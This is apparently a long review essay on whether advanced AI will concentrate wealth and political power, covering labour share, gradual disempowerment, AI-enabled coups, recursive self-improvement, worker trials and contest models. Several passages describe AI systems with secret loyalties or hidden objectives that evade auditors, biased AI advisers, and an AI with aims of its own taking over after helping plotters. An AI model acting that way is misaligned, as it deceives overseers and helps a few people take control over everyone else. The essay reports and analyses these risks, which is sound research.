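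Some people will also want a human to do certain things, such as perform a concert. Trammell takes up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and shows that it could overturn his earlier conclusion. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human performance. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only up to one. Keep L at 1, and let prices follow the satisfaction that a little more of each good would add. When K is 1, about 9 percent of spending goes to human performers. When K is 5, it is 52 percent, and when K is 10, it is nearly 99 percent. People have so many machine-made goods that they will pay almost nothing for more, and they spend their money on concerts. A mild taste for human work could thus keep the labour share high.

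Trammell nevertheless thinks labour's share will probably fall towards zero. Natural beaches and patented goods will stay scarce too, and their owners will compete with performers for people's money. Demand for weapons or lawyers may never level off, because each buyer wants more than the other side has. A concert also takes up an evening that the audience could spend on machine-made entertainment that is better in every way except that no human performs it. Even if labour kept a large share, a few stars might receive most of it. These are guesses about the tastes of people who will be much richer than anyone now alive, and Trammell presents them as arguments "of varying rigor".

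### When owners lose control as well

Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that much of this economic debate leaves its key assumptions unstated, some of them absurd. Trammell and Patel's forecast, for example, depends on people continuing to own the machines. A reader objected under their essay that AI systems might come to own the machines instead. In a fast transition, new forms of capital would keep appearing, AI systems would understand them better than human investors, and the human share of ownership might fall to nearly zero.

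*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this more radical possibility, in which owners and officials lose control along with everybody else, even if no AI system rebels. The paper argues that economies and governments serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments cannot function without human work and thought. People easily overlook this dependence because they have never seen a society without it. AI could end it while elections and markets continue as before.

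The owner of a shipping company might let an AI system choose routes, then suppliers, then investments. She could overrule any decision, but she couldn't check thousands of them an hour. If she slowed the system down until she understood it, she would lose customers to rivals who work faster and charge less because they don't check. Otherwise, she would mostly approve what it proposed. A minister could end up in the same position after asking AI which law to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means. AI could also replace police and soldiers who might have refused an order.

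Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas that ruined their believers have tended to die out with them, so even harmful ideologies needed living followers to last. That limit weakens if AI systems also create and spread ideas. A fix for one system can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, citizens can keep buying what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

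The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through investments or a basic income, while machines direct most economic activity towards purposes that have little to do with people. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities, even as the economy grows.

Owners can delegate decisions and still keep control. Shareholders in large companies understand little of what managers do, yet they can replace managers who lose money. The shipping owner can likewise judge her system by its profits. She would find it harder to judge how well it met aims that are difficult to measure, such as treating employees fairly. It would also be harder to choose a replacement if every candidate was another AI system that she couldn't assess. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people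 could closely oversee AI working at such speed and scale.

Their argument depends on competition. An owner with no serious rival could settle for a slow system that he understood, and stay in charge of it. Fierce competition would force owners to hand over more decisions to machines, but it would also make it harder for any one owner to stay dominant. So the owners Laine fears most, those nobody can displace, are also the best able to keep control of their machines.

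### Do firms need customers?

A common reply to all these arguments is that companies cannot get rich by making their customers poor. In an extreme example in Marginal Revolution, Cowen imagines that Simon Legree, the slave owner in *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, uses advanced AI to produce the whole world's output with a single watt of energy. If Legree hoards it all, he makes no profit. To sell it, he has to lower his prices until other people can afford to buy. Cowen doesn't know where this process would end, but he is almost certain that most of the gains would not stay with capital.

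But buyers need something to offer in return. If Legree's machines already do everything, people without land or savings have no work to sell him, and lower prices don't help people with no income. Legree may also not want profit for its own sake. If he wants a palace or a private army, his machines can supply it without him selling anything.

A whole economy could work in a similar way. A mine sells metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine and to a data centre. The owners spend their profits on more machines, or on a colony on Mars, one of Drago and Laine's examples of what owners might want. Every firm has customers, but no customer is a worker. Such an economy would be very different from today's, since Kulveit and colleagues note that household spending now makes up about 70 percent of American GDP. Korinek and Lockwood (2026)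 describe two stages in the move towards it. In the first, labour matters less but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems also take a growing share of resources for purposes unrelated to human consumption.

The objection is much stronger for the years before that. A supermarket chain or a phone maker would lose sales if households lost their wages, so its owners would have a reason to support payments to the unemployed. But a single company saves the whole wage when it dismisses a worker, and loses only the small part of it that the worker spent on its products. Each company could therefore profit from replacing its staff even if all companies lost sales as a result. Drago and Laine expect most businesses that serve ordinary people to fade as their customers' incomes fall.

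### Will money still mean anything?

Laine argues that wealth would still matter under full automation, though some people expect abundance to make it irrelevant. He reasons that abundance would be finite, so something has to determine who gets what. As long as many people, companies or AI systems trade with one another, they will need prices to determine this. He also counts data centres and factories as capital, and these would keep working if a currency collapsed.

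Wealth might well matter less for comfort, since a person who already has excellent food, housing and medical care gains little from more money. But wealth would still matter where people compete, as in a lawsuit, an election campaign or a war.

Ownership is also a legal claim, which is worth something only while courts and police enforce it. A government with enough power could cancel even the richest person's claims, so wealth would give lasting power only to people whom the government protected or could not safely offend. Laine argues that prices will survive unless a single AI system plans the whole economy. In that case, money might become meaningless, and power would belong to whoever could instruct the system.

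## The case that a small group could control the strongest systems

Ordinary people might have cheap, excellent AI assistants and still have no say over their future, if a few people controlled far stronger systems and no longer needed anybody else's help to act. This concern is separate from the loss of workers' bargaining power, which could happen even if everybody had equally good AI.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes this case in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She worries about a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Nothing close to that exists now. No country earns more than a quarter of world income, no company earns as much as 1 percent, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in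 December 2025, Hadshar said that if AI never improved again, she would expect only the moderate concentration that history has seen before.

Her argument depends on the size of the lead. She suggests thinking of AI systems as workers. Suppose two rival organisations each have 10,000 staff. If both add AI systems that do the work of 90,000 people, neither gains on the other. If only one adds them, it can do ten times as much work as its rival. A customer with a good, cheap AI assistant is better off in both cases, but the assistant doesn't change the ratio between the two organisations.

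*PowerBench* (2026), a paper that measures how much AI models help users who want to shift power, reports that Stead and Hobbs (2026) define extreme concentration in three parts: a group gains control (acquisition), everyone else loses the means to resist (disempowerment), and the arrangement lasts (entrenchment). A lead in AI most directly affects acquisition, while disempowerment depends more on whether the group still needs other people.

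### Why rulers have needed other people

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Hadshar told Qureshi that staging a coup or invading a country also takes many people's cooperation, and that this limits how extreme a project can be. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, an official can delay an order until a court rules on it, and an engineer can take documents to a newspaper.

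Suppose a president secretly plans to cancel an election. The plan needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

A soldier who expects the rest of the army to obey will probably obey too, which is why very small forces have taken over countries. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Other units may stay in barracks because they fear bloodshed, don't know what is happening, or think the coup is popular. So the ability to refuse protects a country only if enough people expect others to refuse. Mature democracies, where people do expect that, almost never have coups.

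If AI replaced soldiers and officials, one decision about whether to obey could replace thousands. Copies of the same model will mostly respond to an order in the same way, so whoever controls the model's training decides for all of them. This could even make tyranny harder, because if the developer had trained the model to obey the law, every copy might refuse a president's illegal order. *PowerBench* notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping anyone to concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI's prohibit eroding civic participation. But the people who control a model can change what it will refuse, and can do so much faster than a general could change what soldiers will refuse. The protection therefore depends on who can make that change and whether anybody else would notice.

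### Seizure, wealth and control of what people know

Hadshar describes three ways a small group could turn a lead in AI into political control, and expects them to work in combination. One is to seize institutions by force or stealth, which is the subject of *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. A country might build military AI that obeys its head of state even when the orders are illegal. A developer might give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until whoever they secretly serve needs them. An attacker with much better AI might break into many military systems at once.

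Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though only simple ones that are easy to find. A well-hidden loyalty to a small group could escape auditors who have too little access, or whose own AI is much weaker than the AI they are inspecting. If the disloyal system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Armed forces have good reason to test for this before they trust a machine with weapons. Hadshar agrees, but thinks competition between great powers could lead them to rush the testing. Even a successful coup would give the group control of only one country, and no government today makes all the world's important decisions.

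Wealth is a slower route. People earn about $50 trillion a year for their work, roughly half of world output, and a company with the only AI able to do most of that work might eventually collect a similar sum. In the extreme case, a country or company would outgrow the rest of the world. If it began with half of world output and grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else grew by 5 percent, it would have 99 percent after about 34 years. Hadshar lists reasons to doubt this. The leader would have to give up much of its gain from trade. It would also have to keep its technology from spreading, in this example for more than three decades, which seems the least likely part of the scenario. She also considers a race to claim resources in space, but is unsure that arriving first would bring a lasting advantage.

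The remaining route is to limit what other people can find out, so that they don't notice the change or can't agree on a response. Companies and governments can keep their strongest systems secret. Events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI, and the AI that people consult may favour the firm that made it, whether by design or because nobody checked. People with the best systems could also lobby each legislator individually, although Hadshar admits that human defences against persuasion may be good.

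She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which has a small lead over its rivals. The US government puts all American AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. The president later proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, which would give the new firm 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if he does. Citizens who ask their own assistants, made by the same two companies, hear that the merger is in the national interest. The proposal quietly fails, without anyone having to stage a coup.

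Elections could continue under such an arrangement. Hadshar told Qureshi that she doesn't expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. Instead, parties might use biased AI to choose their candidates, who would compete over how much money to give unemployed people. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment.

Qureshi objected that people who knew their information came from AI would distrust it. Hadshar replied that people have learned to believe much of what they read on the internet. They might stop using AI if it were obviously unreliable, so she worries more about bias that is too slight to put them off. She also thinks that journalists and courts may matter more here than the general public. She acknowledges that this part of her case has the least research behind it, but it also requires the smallest lead, because Apex needs only to supply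 the advice that everyone relies on.

### Would the control last?

Concentrated power does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts it must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. Qureshi raised Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as tyrannies that ended, and Hadshar answered that rival countries conquered the first and outcompeted the second. A group that controlled the whole world would have no rivals. If machines did all the work and all the fighting, strikes and uprisings would not work. Dictators also die, but a government run by AI might keep following a dead ruler's wishes. If several powers survived, AI might let them make binding agreements to leave one another in control permanently.

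Hadshar says only that the binding agreements might become possible. Strikes and uprisings would stop being a threat only if automation were nearly complete, and rivals would be absent only if someone had already won. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), whom *PowerBench* also cites, describe a more familiar danger, that people who hold political power shape the institutions that keep them in it. This could begin much earlier, and without a machine that carries out a dead person's wishes.

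### Can automated research turn a short lead into a lasting one?

All these routes become harder if several developers stay close in capability, since each can expose the others and supply a government with an alternative. Hadshar expects one of them to pull away mainly because AI could take over AI research. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. A very fast version of this is called an intelligence explosion.

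The same lead in time can produce a much larger gap in ability when progress is fast. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both improve by 10 points a year on some scale of ability. The leader is 5 points ahead. It then automates its research and improves by 100 points a year. Six months later the follower automates its own research, but by then the gap is 50 points. The gap stays at 50 while both improve at the new pace. If the leader runs into a limit, the follower catches up within months.

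Automated research therefore widens a lead but does not necessarily make it last. For the gap to keep growing, progress would have to keep speeding up, or the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to hold the follower back, for example by buying up the available chips or persuading a government to put it in charge. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that rapid change might give political elites a brief spike in power, which they could use to capture institutions. They also think that small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large differences in power.

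Their main concern is whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because discoveries might get harder faster than the machines got better at making them. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Algorithms and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The number c measures how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate c at 6.5, so an algorithm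 twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points. The number e is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point of capability. It has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 percent. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

No one has measured e directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from what Anthropic's staff say. In the company's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

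With a gain of 9 percent, r × e × c is about 0.56. Each point of progress would then lead to about 0.56 of a further point, which would lead to about 0.32 of another, and the extra gains would shrink toward zero. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

The true figure may be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. Research needs experiments as well as people, so making people faster speeds up only part of the work. But 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and each new point of capability probably helps researchers more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration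 in the near future.

Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show that both companies use AI far more in research than they did, but lines of code and computing time don't measure discoveries, and the 100-fold rise may have started from a very small share. Neither company publishes what it spends on running AI for research, one of the numbers an outsider would need to calculate e. The public might therefore be among the last to know if the loop became self-sustaining.

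Several things could stop the loop even after it had started. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use 50 units of computing each. If AI cuts one of them to a single unit, the total falls from 100 to 51, and further work on that process can save at most one more unit. Progress would be fast at first, then stall until AI improved the other process too. Experiments also need chips. By one estimate, 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, so a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips. More chips need more data centres, which other people can still block. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

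A lead can also grow through ordinary business. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which train better models. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as obvious that this already happens inside AI firms. This process is slower than an intelligence explosion, and rivals with rich investors can follow.

They expect any acceleration to come first in work that a machine can easily check, such as software and mathematics. The leader might then be far ahead in programming but hardly ahead in politics or military planning. In that case, breaking into computer systems would become easier long before superhuman persuasion became possible, and a group that depended on persuasion might have no special advantage.

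### Who would stand in the way

Hadshar accepts that AI may never become powerful enough for this. In a survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated only by 2116. There may also be a low limit to what any intelligence can achieve in persuasion or research. She replies that AI could automate a large part of human work while still well short of that level. That would be enough to weaken workers, but a group that still needed thousands of programmers and soldiers would have to worry that they might refuse.

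Rivals might also stay close behind. In August 2025 METR published forecasts of whether the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median forecast was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among forecasters with strong records. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI system might be able to build its successor alone but no faster than people would. A short lead would become much more valuable only if progress sped up.

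Powerful people also have much to lose, because if a dozen people controlled everything, nearly all of today's ministers, generals and billionaires would be outside the group. In a democracy they could use courts, newspapers and elections to stop it, and most voters would be on their side. Hadshar considers this one of the best reasons for hope, and adds that AI might help large numbers of people coordinate quickly. But opponents would have to recognise the danger while they could still act. The group could buy them off one at a time, and an official who expected it to win might prefer to join early. Hadshar told Qureshi that she was not counting on everybody suddenly becoming sensible, since that had not happened before.

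A would-be ruler also has to trust the machines. If people worry that AI pursues aims of its own, they may deploy less of it, and plotters may fear that it will turn on them. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, people who seize power with AI have to give it the means to do so, and they can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the system had other aims, the plotters would already have done most of the work of a takeover for it. This is a strong reason not to attempt a coup, but it deters only those who believe it. Someone who trusted their own system, or feared that a rival was about to act first, might go ahead anyway.

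Some people might welcome concentration because a single developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety, and a single world power would have nobody to fight. Fewer people would also be able to misuse AI to make biological weapons. Hadshar replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce these dangers without giving anybody unlimited power. She adds that the contest to become the single winner could worsen other dangers from AI, because powerful people might take bigger risks to avoid losing.

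### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated AI risks, including this one. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

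Experts gave power centralisation an average severity score of 3.47 out of 5, just below the 3.49 of the three highest-scoring risks among the 24. Some 23.5 percent of them included it among the three risks that concerned them most, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18 percent if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and at 11 percent with practical, cost-effective measures. They expected such measures to help more against reckless competition between developers, where the chance fell from about 17 percent to 7. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes alone can hardly reverse this.

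These numbers are not estimates of the danger that Hadshar describes, because the category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert who expected much more inequality, but did not expect anybody to take control, could still give it a high score. A loss of $100 billion is also far less severe than the end of self-government. Only experts who claimed relevant knowledge rated the severity of each risk, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good records do. Power centralisation was among the risks the experts disagreed about most, partly because there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it happens.

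## Whether equal access to AI removes the advantage of skill and money

Even if no developer pulls far ahead and everyone can buy the same AI at the same price, skilled people might still get better results from it, and rich people could still buy more of it. How far cheap intelligence weakens elites depends on how much these advantages shrink. Researchers have tested the effect of skill in trials with thousands of workers. Money matters most in contests such as lawsuits and elections, where a person gains only by beating someone else, and there is less evidence about these contests.

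### Trials with individual workers

The best-known early studies found that AI helped weaker workers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised their productivity by 15 percent on average. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports gains of 35 percent for the bottom fifth and zero for the top fifth. In an experiment on professional writing, Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT improved weak writers' work more than strong writers'. One explanation for both results is that AI gives everyone the same baseline, which most helps people who start below it.

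In a trial in Kenya, access to the same AI adviser appears to have widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave an adviser based on GPT-4 to a randomly chosen group among 640 small-business owners and tracked revenues and profits. The journal version reports no clear effect on average. The adviser made owners who had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10 percent worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

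These studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show what current AI can do. Newer trials of AI assistants have still found levelling. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem like those they might meet at work, and let some of them use AI. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without AI, but the gap was only about a quarter as large (0.139) with it. The trial covered a much wider range of people than most earlier ones, which had compared people in the same job, whom an employer had already selected for similar ability. When the participants later did an exercise without AI, the gap between the groups was still there.

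*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service staff at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. The company randomly chose which of them got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution at the start of each chat. Staff could use the draft, change it or ignore it. Those with the lowest customer ratings before the trial improved most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back about the same problem.

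The best staff were sceptical of the drafts and used them less than their colleagues, so blind trust probably doesn't explain why their performance declined. Staff at Taobao handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant stayed away from each chat for longer and answered more slowly. The gap between workers therefore narrowed partly because good workers got worse, which an employer could avoid by giving the assistant only to the people it helps.

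### Whether the user has to judge the answer

The Kenyan result makes sense if AI widens gaps when users have to judge its advice. Suppose it gives a shopkeeper ten suggestions. Six would each raise her profit by $100, and four would each lower it by $150. If she follows all ten, her profit doesn't change. A shopkeeper who can spot and reject the bad ones gains $600, and one who tends to pick the bad ones loses money. At Taobao, by contrast, staff mostly choose among refunds, exchanges and repairs under standard procedures, so a poor suggestion can do only limited harm.

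Otis and colleagues found direct support for this explanation. Strong and weak owners asked the adviser similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it. The early research on management consultants also supports it. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that more able consultants benefited more on tasks beyond the AI's capabilities. Loury thinks that whether AI substitutes for ability or complements it depends partly on whether its users can direct it.

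The trial by Cruces and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this pattern, because it also used an open-ended business problem and yet the gap shrank. But its participants only had to complete an exercise, while the Kenyan owners had to spend money on what they chose and bear the consequences. An answer that reads well can still fail in a shop, so trials that score written work may exaggerate how much AI equalizes people's success.

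Differences in judgment could also grow over time. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) offers a mathematical model in which a low-skilled user cannot tell good output from bad. Checking would waste her effort, so she doesn't do it and learns little. A high-skilled user can aim her effort at the mistakes, so she keeps working and stays skilled. The population gradually separates into high-skilled and low-skilled groups, with few people in between. This happens only if people differ in their ability to check.

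Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a danger that exists even when AI advice is excellent. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. In this model, very accurate personal advice can remove so much of the reason to learn that the shared knowledge eventually disappears. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows how fast such changes would occur. But they suggest that a trial lasting a few weeks could find levelling that would not persist.

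### When AI agents do the work

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, whereas an assistant only suggests what to do. Assistants have been found to narrow the gap between more and less skilled users, but Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, doubt that this would still hold for agents that run whole business processes. An agent might make its user's skill unnecessary, or it might take so many steps that only a skilled user could tell when it had gone wrong.

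Alibaba also tested this at Taobao, in a randomised trial from August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent handled standard requests, less than 10 percent of the total, while a worker supervised and could take over. Chats became shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kinds of chat the agent could handle. Workers could usually rescue a chat when the agent met a problem beyond its ability. They were much less successful once the customer was angry, partly because they made less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. They did better when they stepped in early on their own judgment. A good supervisor therefore had to notice trouble before the monitoring software flagged it, which is a different skill from knowing the refund rules.

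The trial is two years old, and agents have improved greatly since. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Novices reached their goal and had hard evidence of it, such as a passed test, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at intermediate level and above. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for the rest.

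A "novice" here is someone new to the subject of the task, even if they can program. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people outside software reached verified success 29 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for people in software jobs. Agents have thus removed most of the advantage of knowing how to program, but people who understand the problem still do about twice as well as people who don't. That advantage levels off early, and deep experts do only slightly better than people with a working knowledge. This supports a modest version of the case for dispersal, in which AI brings competent people nearly level with the best but helps beginners much less.

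The figures have weaknesses. An AI model rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert in a session that goes well. Anthropic also sells the product, and nobody assigned users to tasks at random. However, outside research on programmers also finds that experience still helps. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced developers.

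Faster work also doesn't necessarily bring more success. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they moved from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work alone. Developers wrote much more code, but the gain shrank at each stage before the release of a finished product. From this, the researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The two are hard to substitute for each other, so if AI becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human work, developers use only about 2.5 percent more AI for each hour of human work. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people did not spend more total time on apps.

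### A formula for contests

Where people compete for something fixed in amount, what matters is how much better one side is than the other. Economists often describe such contests with a formula named after Gordon Tullock, which has been standard for forty years, according to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026). Let x and y be the amounts of intelligence that two sides buy. The chance that the first side wins is

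p = x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r measures how strongly extra intelligence affects the result. If r is 0, the outcome is a coin toss no matter how much intelligence each side buys. If r is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of intelligence is a ticket. If r is very large, the side that buys slightly more almost always wins, as *On Stability and Learning of Competitive Equilibrium in Generalized Fisher Market Models* (2025) explains. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" when r is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1, and gives conventional and guerrilla war as examples.

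Suppose a landlord can spend ten times as much on AI as his tenant. If r is 1, he wins 10 times out of 11, or 91 percent of the time. If r is 0.3, he wins 67 percent of the time, because 10^0.3 is about 2, so his tenfold budget counts only as much as a twofold budget would at r = 1. If the price of AI then falls by 90 percent for both of them, each can buy ten times as much, so x becomes 10x and y becomes 10y. The factor 10^r appears in every term of the formula and cancels out, so the landlord's chances of winning stay at 91 percent when r is 1 and 67 percent when r is 0.3.

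Equal access to cheap AI therefore doesn't by itself make a contest between unequal budgets fairer, and it can make the contest less fair. Suppose that the landlord and the tenant each have ten units of ability of their own, that r is 1, and that the landlord can afford ten units of AI while the tenant can afford one. The landlord has 20 units in total to the tenant's 11, and wins 65 percent of the time. After the price of AI falls by nine-tenths, he has 110 units to her 20 and wins 85 percent of the time. Their equal abilities now matter less because AI makes up most of the two sides' combined total. As AI gets still cheaper, the landlord's chance of winning approaches 91 percent, which is his share of the combined budgets.

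A price cut helps the tenant a great deal if she could previously afford no AI. The formula gives a contestant who brings no intelligence no chance of winning. If cheap AI lets her bring a tenth as much as the landlord, she wins 9 percent of the time at r = 1 and 33 percent at r = 0.3.

Contests also become more even if more thinking stops helping beyond some point. Suppose five units of AI are enough to find every argument in the case, and r is 1. At the old price, the landlord uses five of his ten units and the tenant uses her only one, so he wins 83 percent of the time. If the price falls by four-fifths, she can afford five units too. The landlord can then afford 50, but the extra 45 would be useless, so the contest is even. The "good enough" argument can therefore apply even when people have opponents. Whether cheap AI levels contests depends on how large r is and how soon more thinking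 stops helping.

### What extra thinking buys

Board games offer the cleanest measurements, because researchers can give one computer player more compute than another and count the wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time, the rate the formula gives at r = 1.

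Jones points out that a simple game has the same odds. Each side draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the side with the highest number wins. If one side draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first side wins two times in three. Thinking about a move may partly work the same way, with a player who has more compute considering more ideas and using the best of them. Jones says the matching odds could be a coincidence.

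Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained players for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They fitted an equation that is the contest formula in a different notation, and found an r of 0.55 in both games. Applied to Jones's results, the same equation gives about 1.3. They do not know why the games differ. The richer side's advantage varies a lot over this range:

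| r | Source | Richer side wins at 10 to 1 | Richer side wins at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Hex, as fitted by Neumann and Gros | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 | Hex, by the two-thirds rule of Jones | 91% | 99% |
| 0.55 | Connect Four and Pentago | 78% | 93% |
| 0.3 | The landlord and tenant example | 67% | 80% |

These values are for training compute, while a tenant or a campaign buys inference. Jones also varied how much compute the trained players used before each move, and found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much compute during play. At that rate, r for inference in Hex would be about 15 percent lower than r for training, but still close to 1.

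All these games also have a ceiling, because more compute is useless once a player makes no mistakes. On a nine-by-nine Hex board, a single graphics card could train such a player in under three hours. But harder games need far more compute to reach the ceiling. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the nine-by-nine board needed over 100,000 times as much as the three-by-three board. Training also did no good at all below a minimum amount of compute, which quadrupled with each extra row and column. In a hard contest, a poor side could spend its whole budget without reaching the point where AI starts to help.

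The value of r may be different in a courtroom than in Hex, because a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner. For language models, Sharp and colleagues cite research in which larger groups of agents did better on complex tasks, especially the hardest ones. When the agents were very similar, however, their answers overlapped and the returns could fall sharply. If fifty copies of one model search the same legal database, most of them will find the same twelve cases, which would make r small and help the poorer side. A rich side could avoid this by buying agents based on different models with different tools, which Sharp and colleagues say can sustain the gains.

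### Bargaining by agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents haggled on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then made deals for bicycles, a snowboard and other belongings without consulting them again. Participants who had asked their agents to bargain hard did not pay less as buyers, and they got higher prices as sellers almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices.

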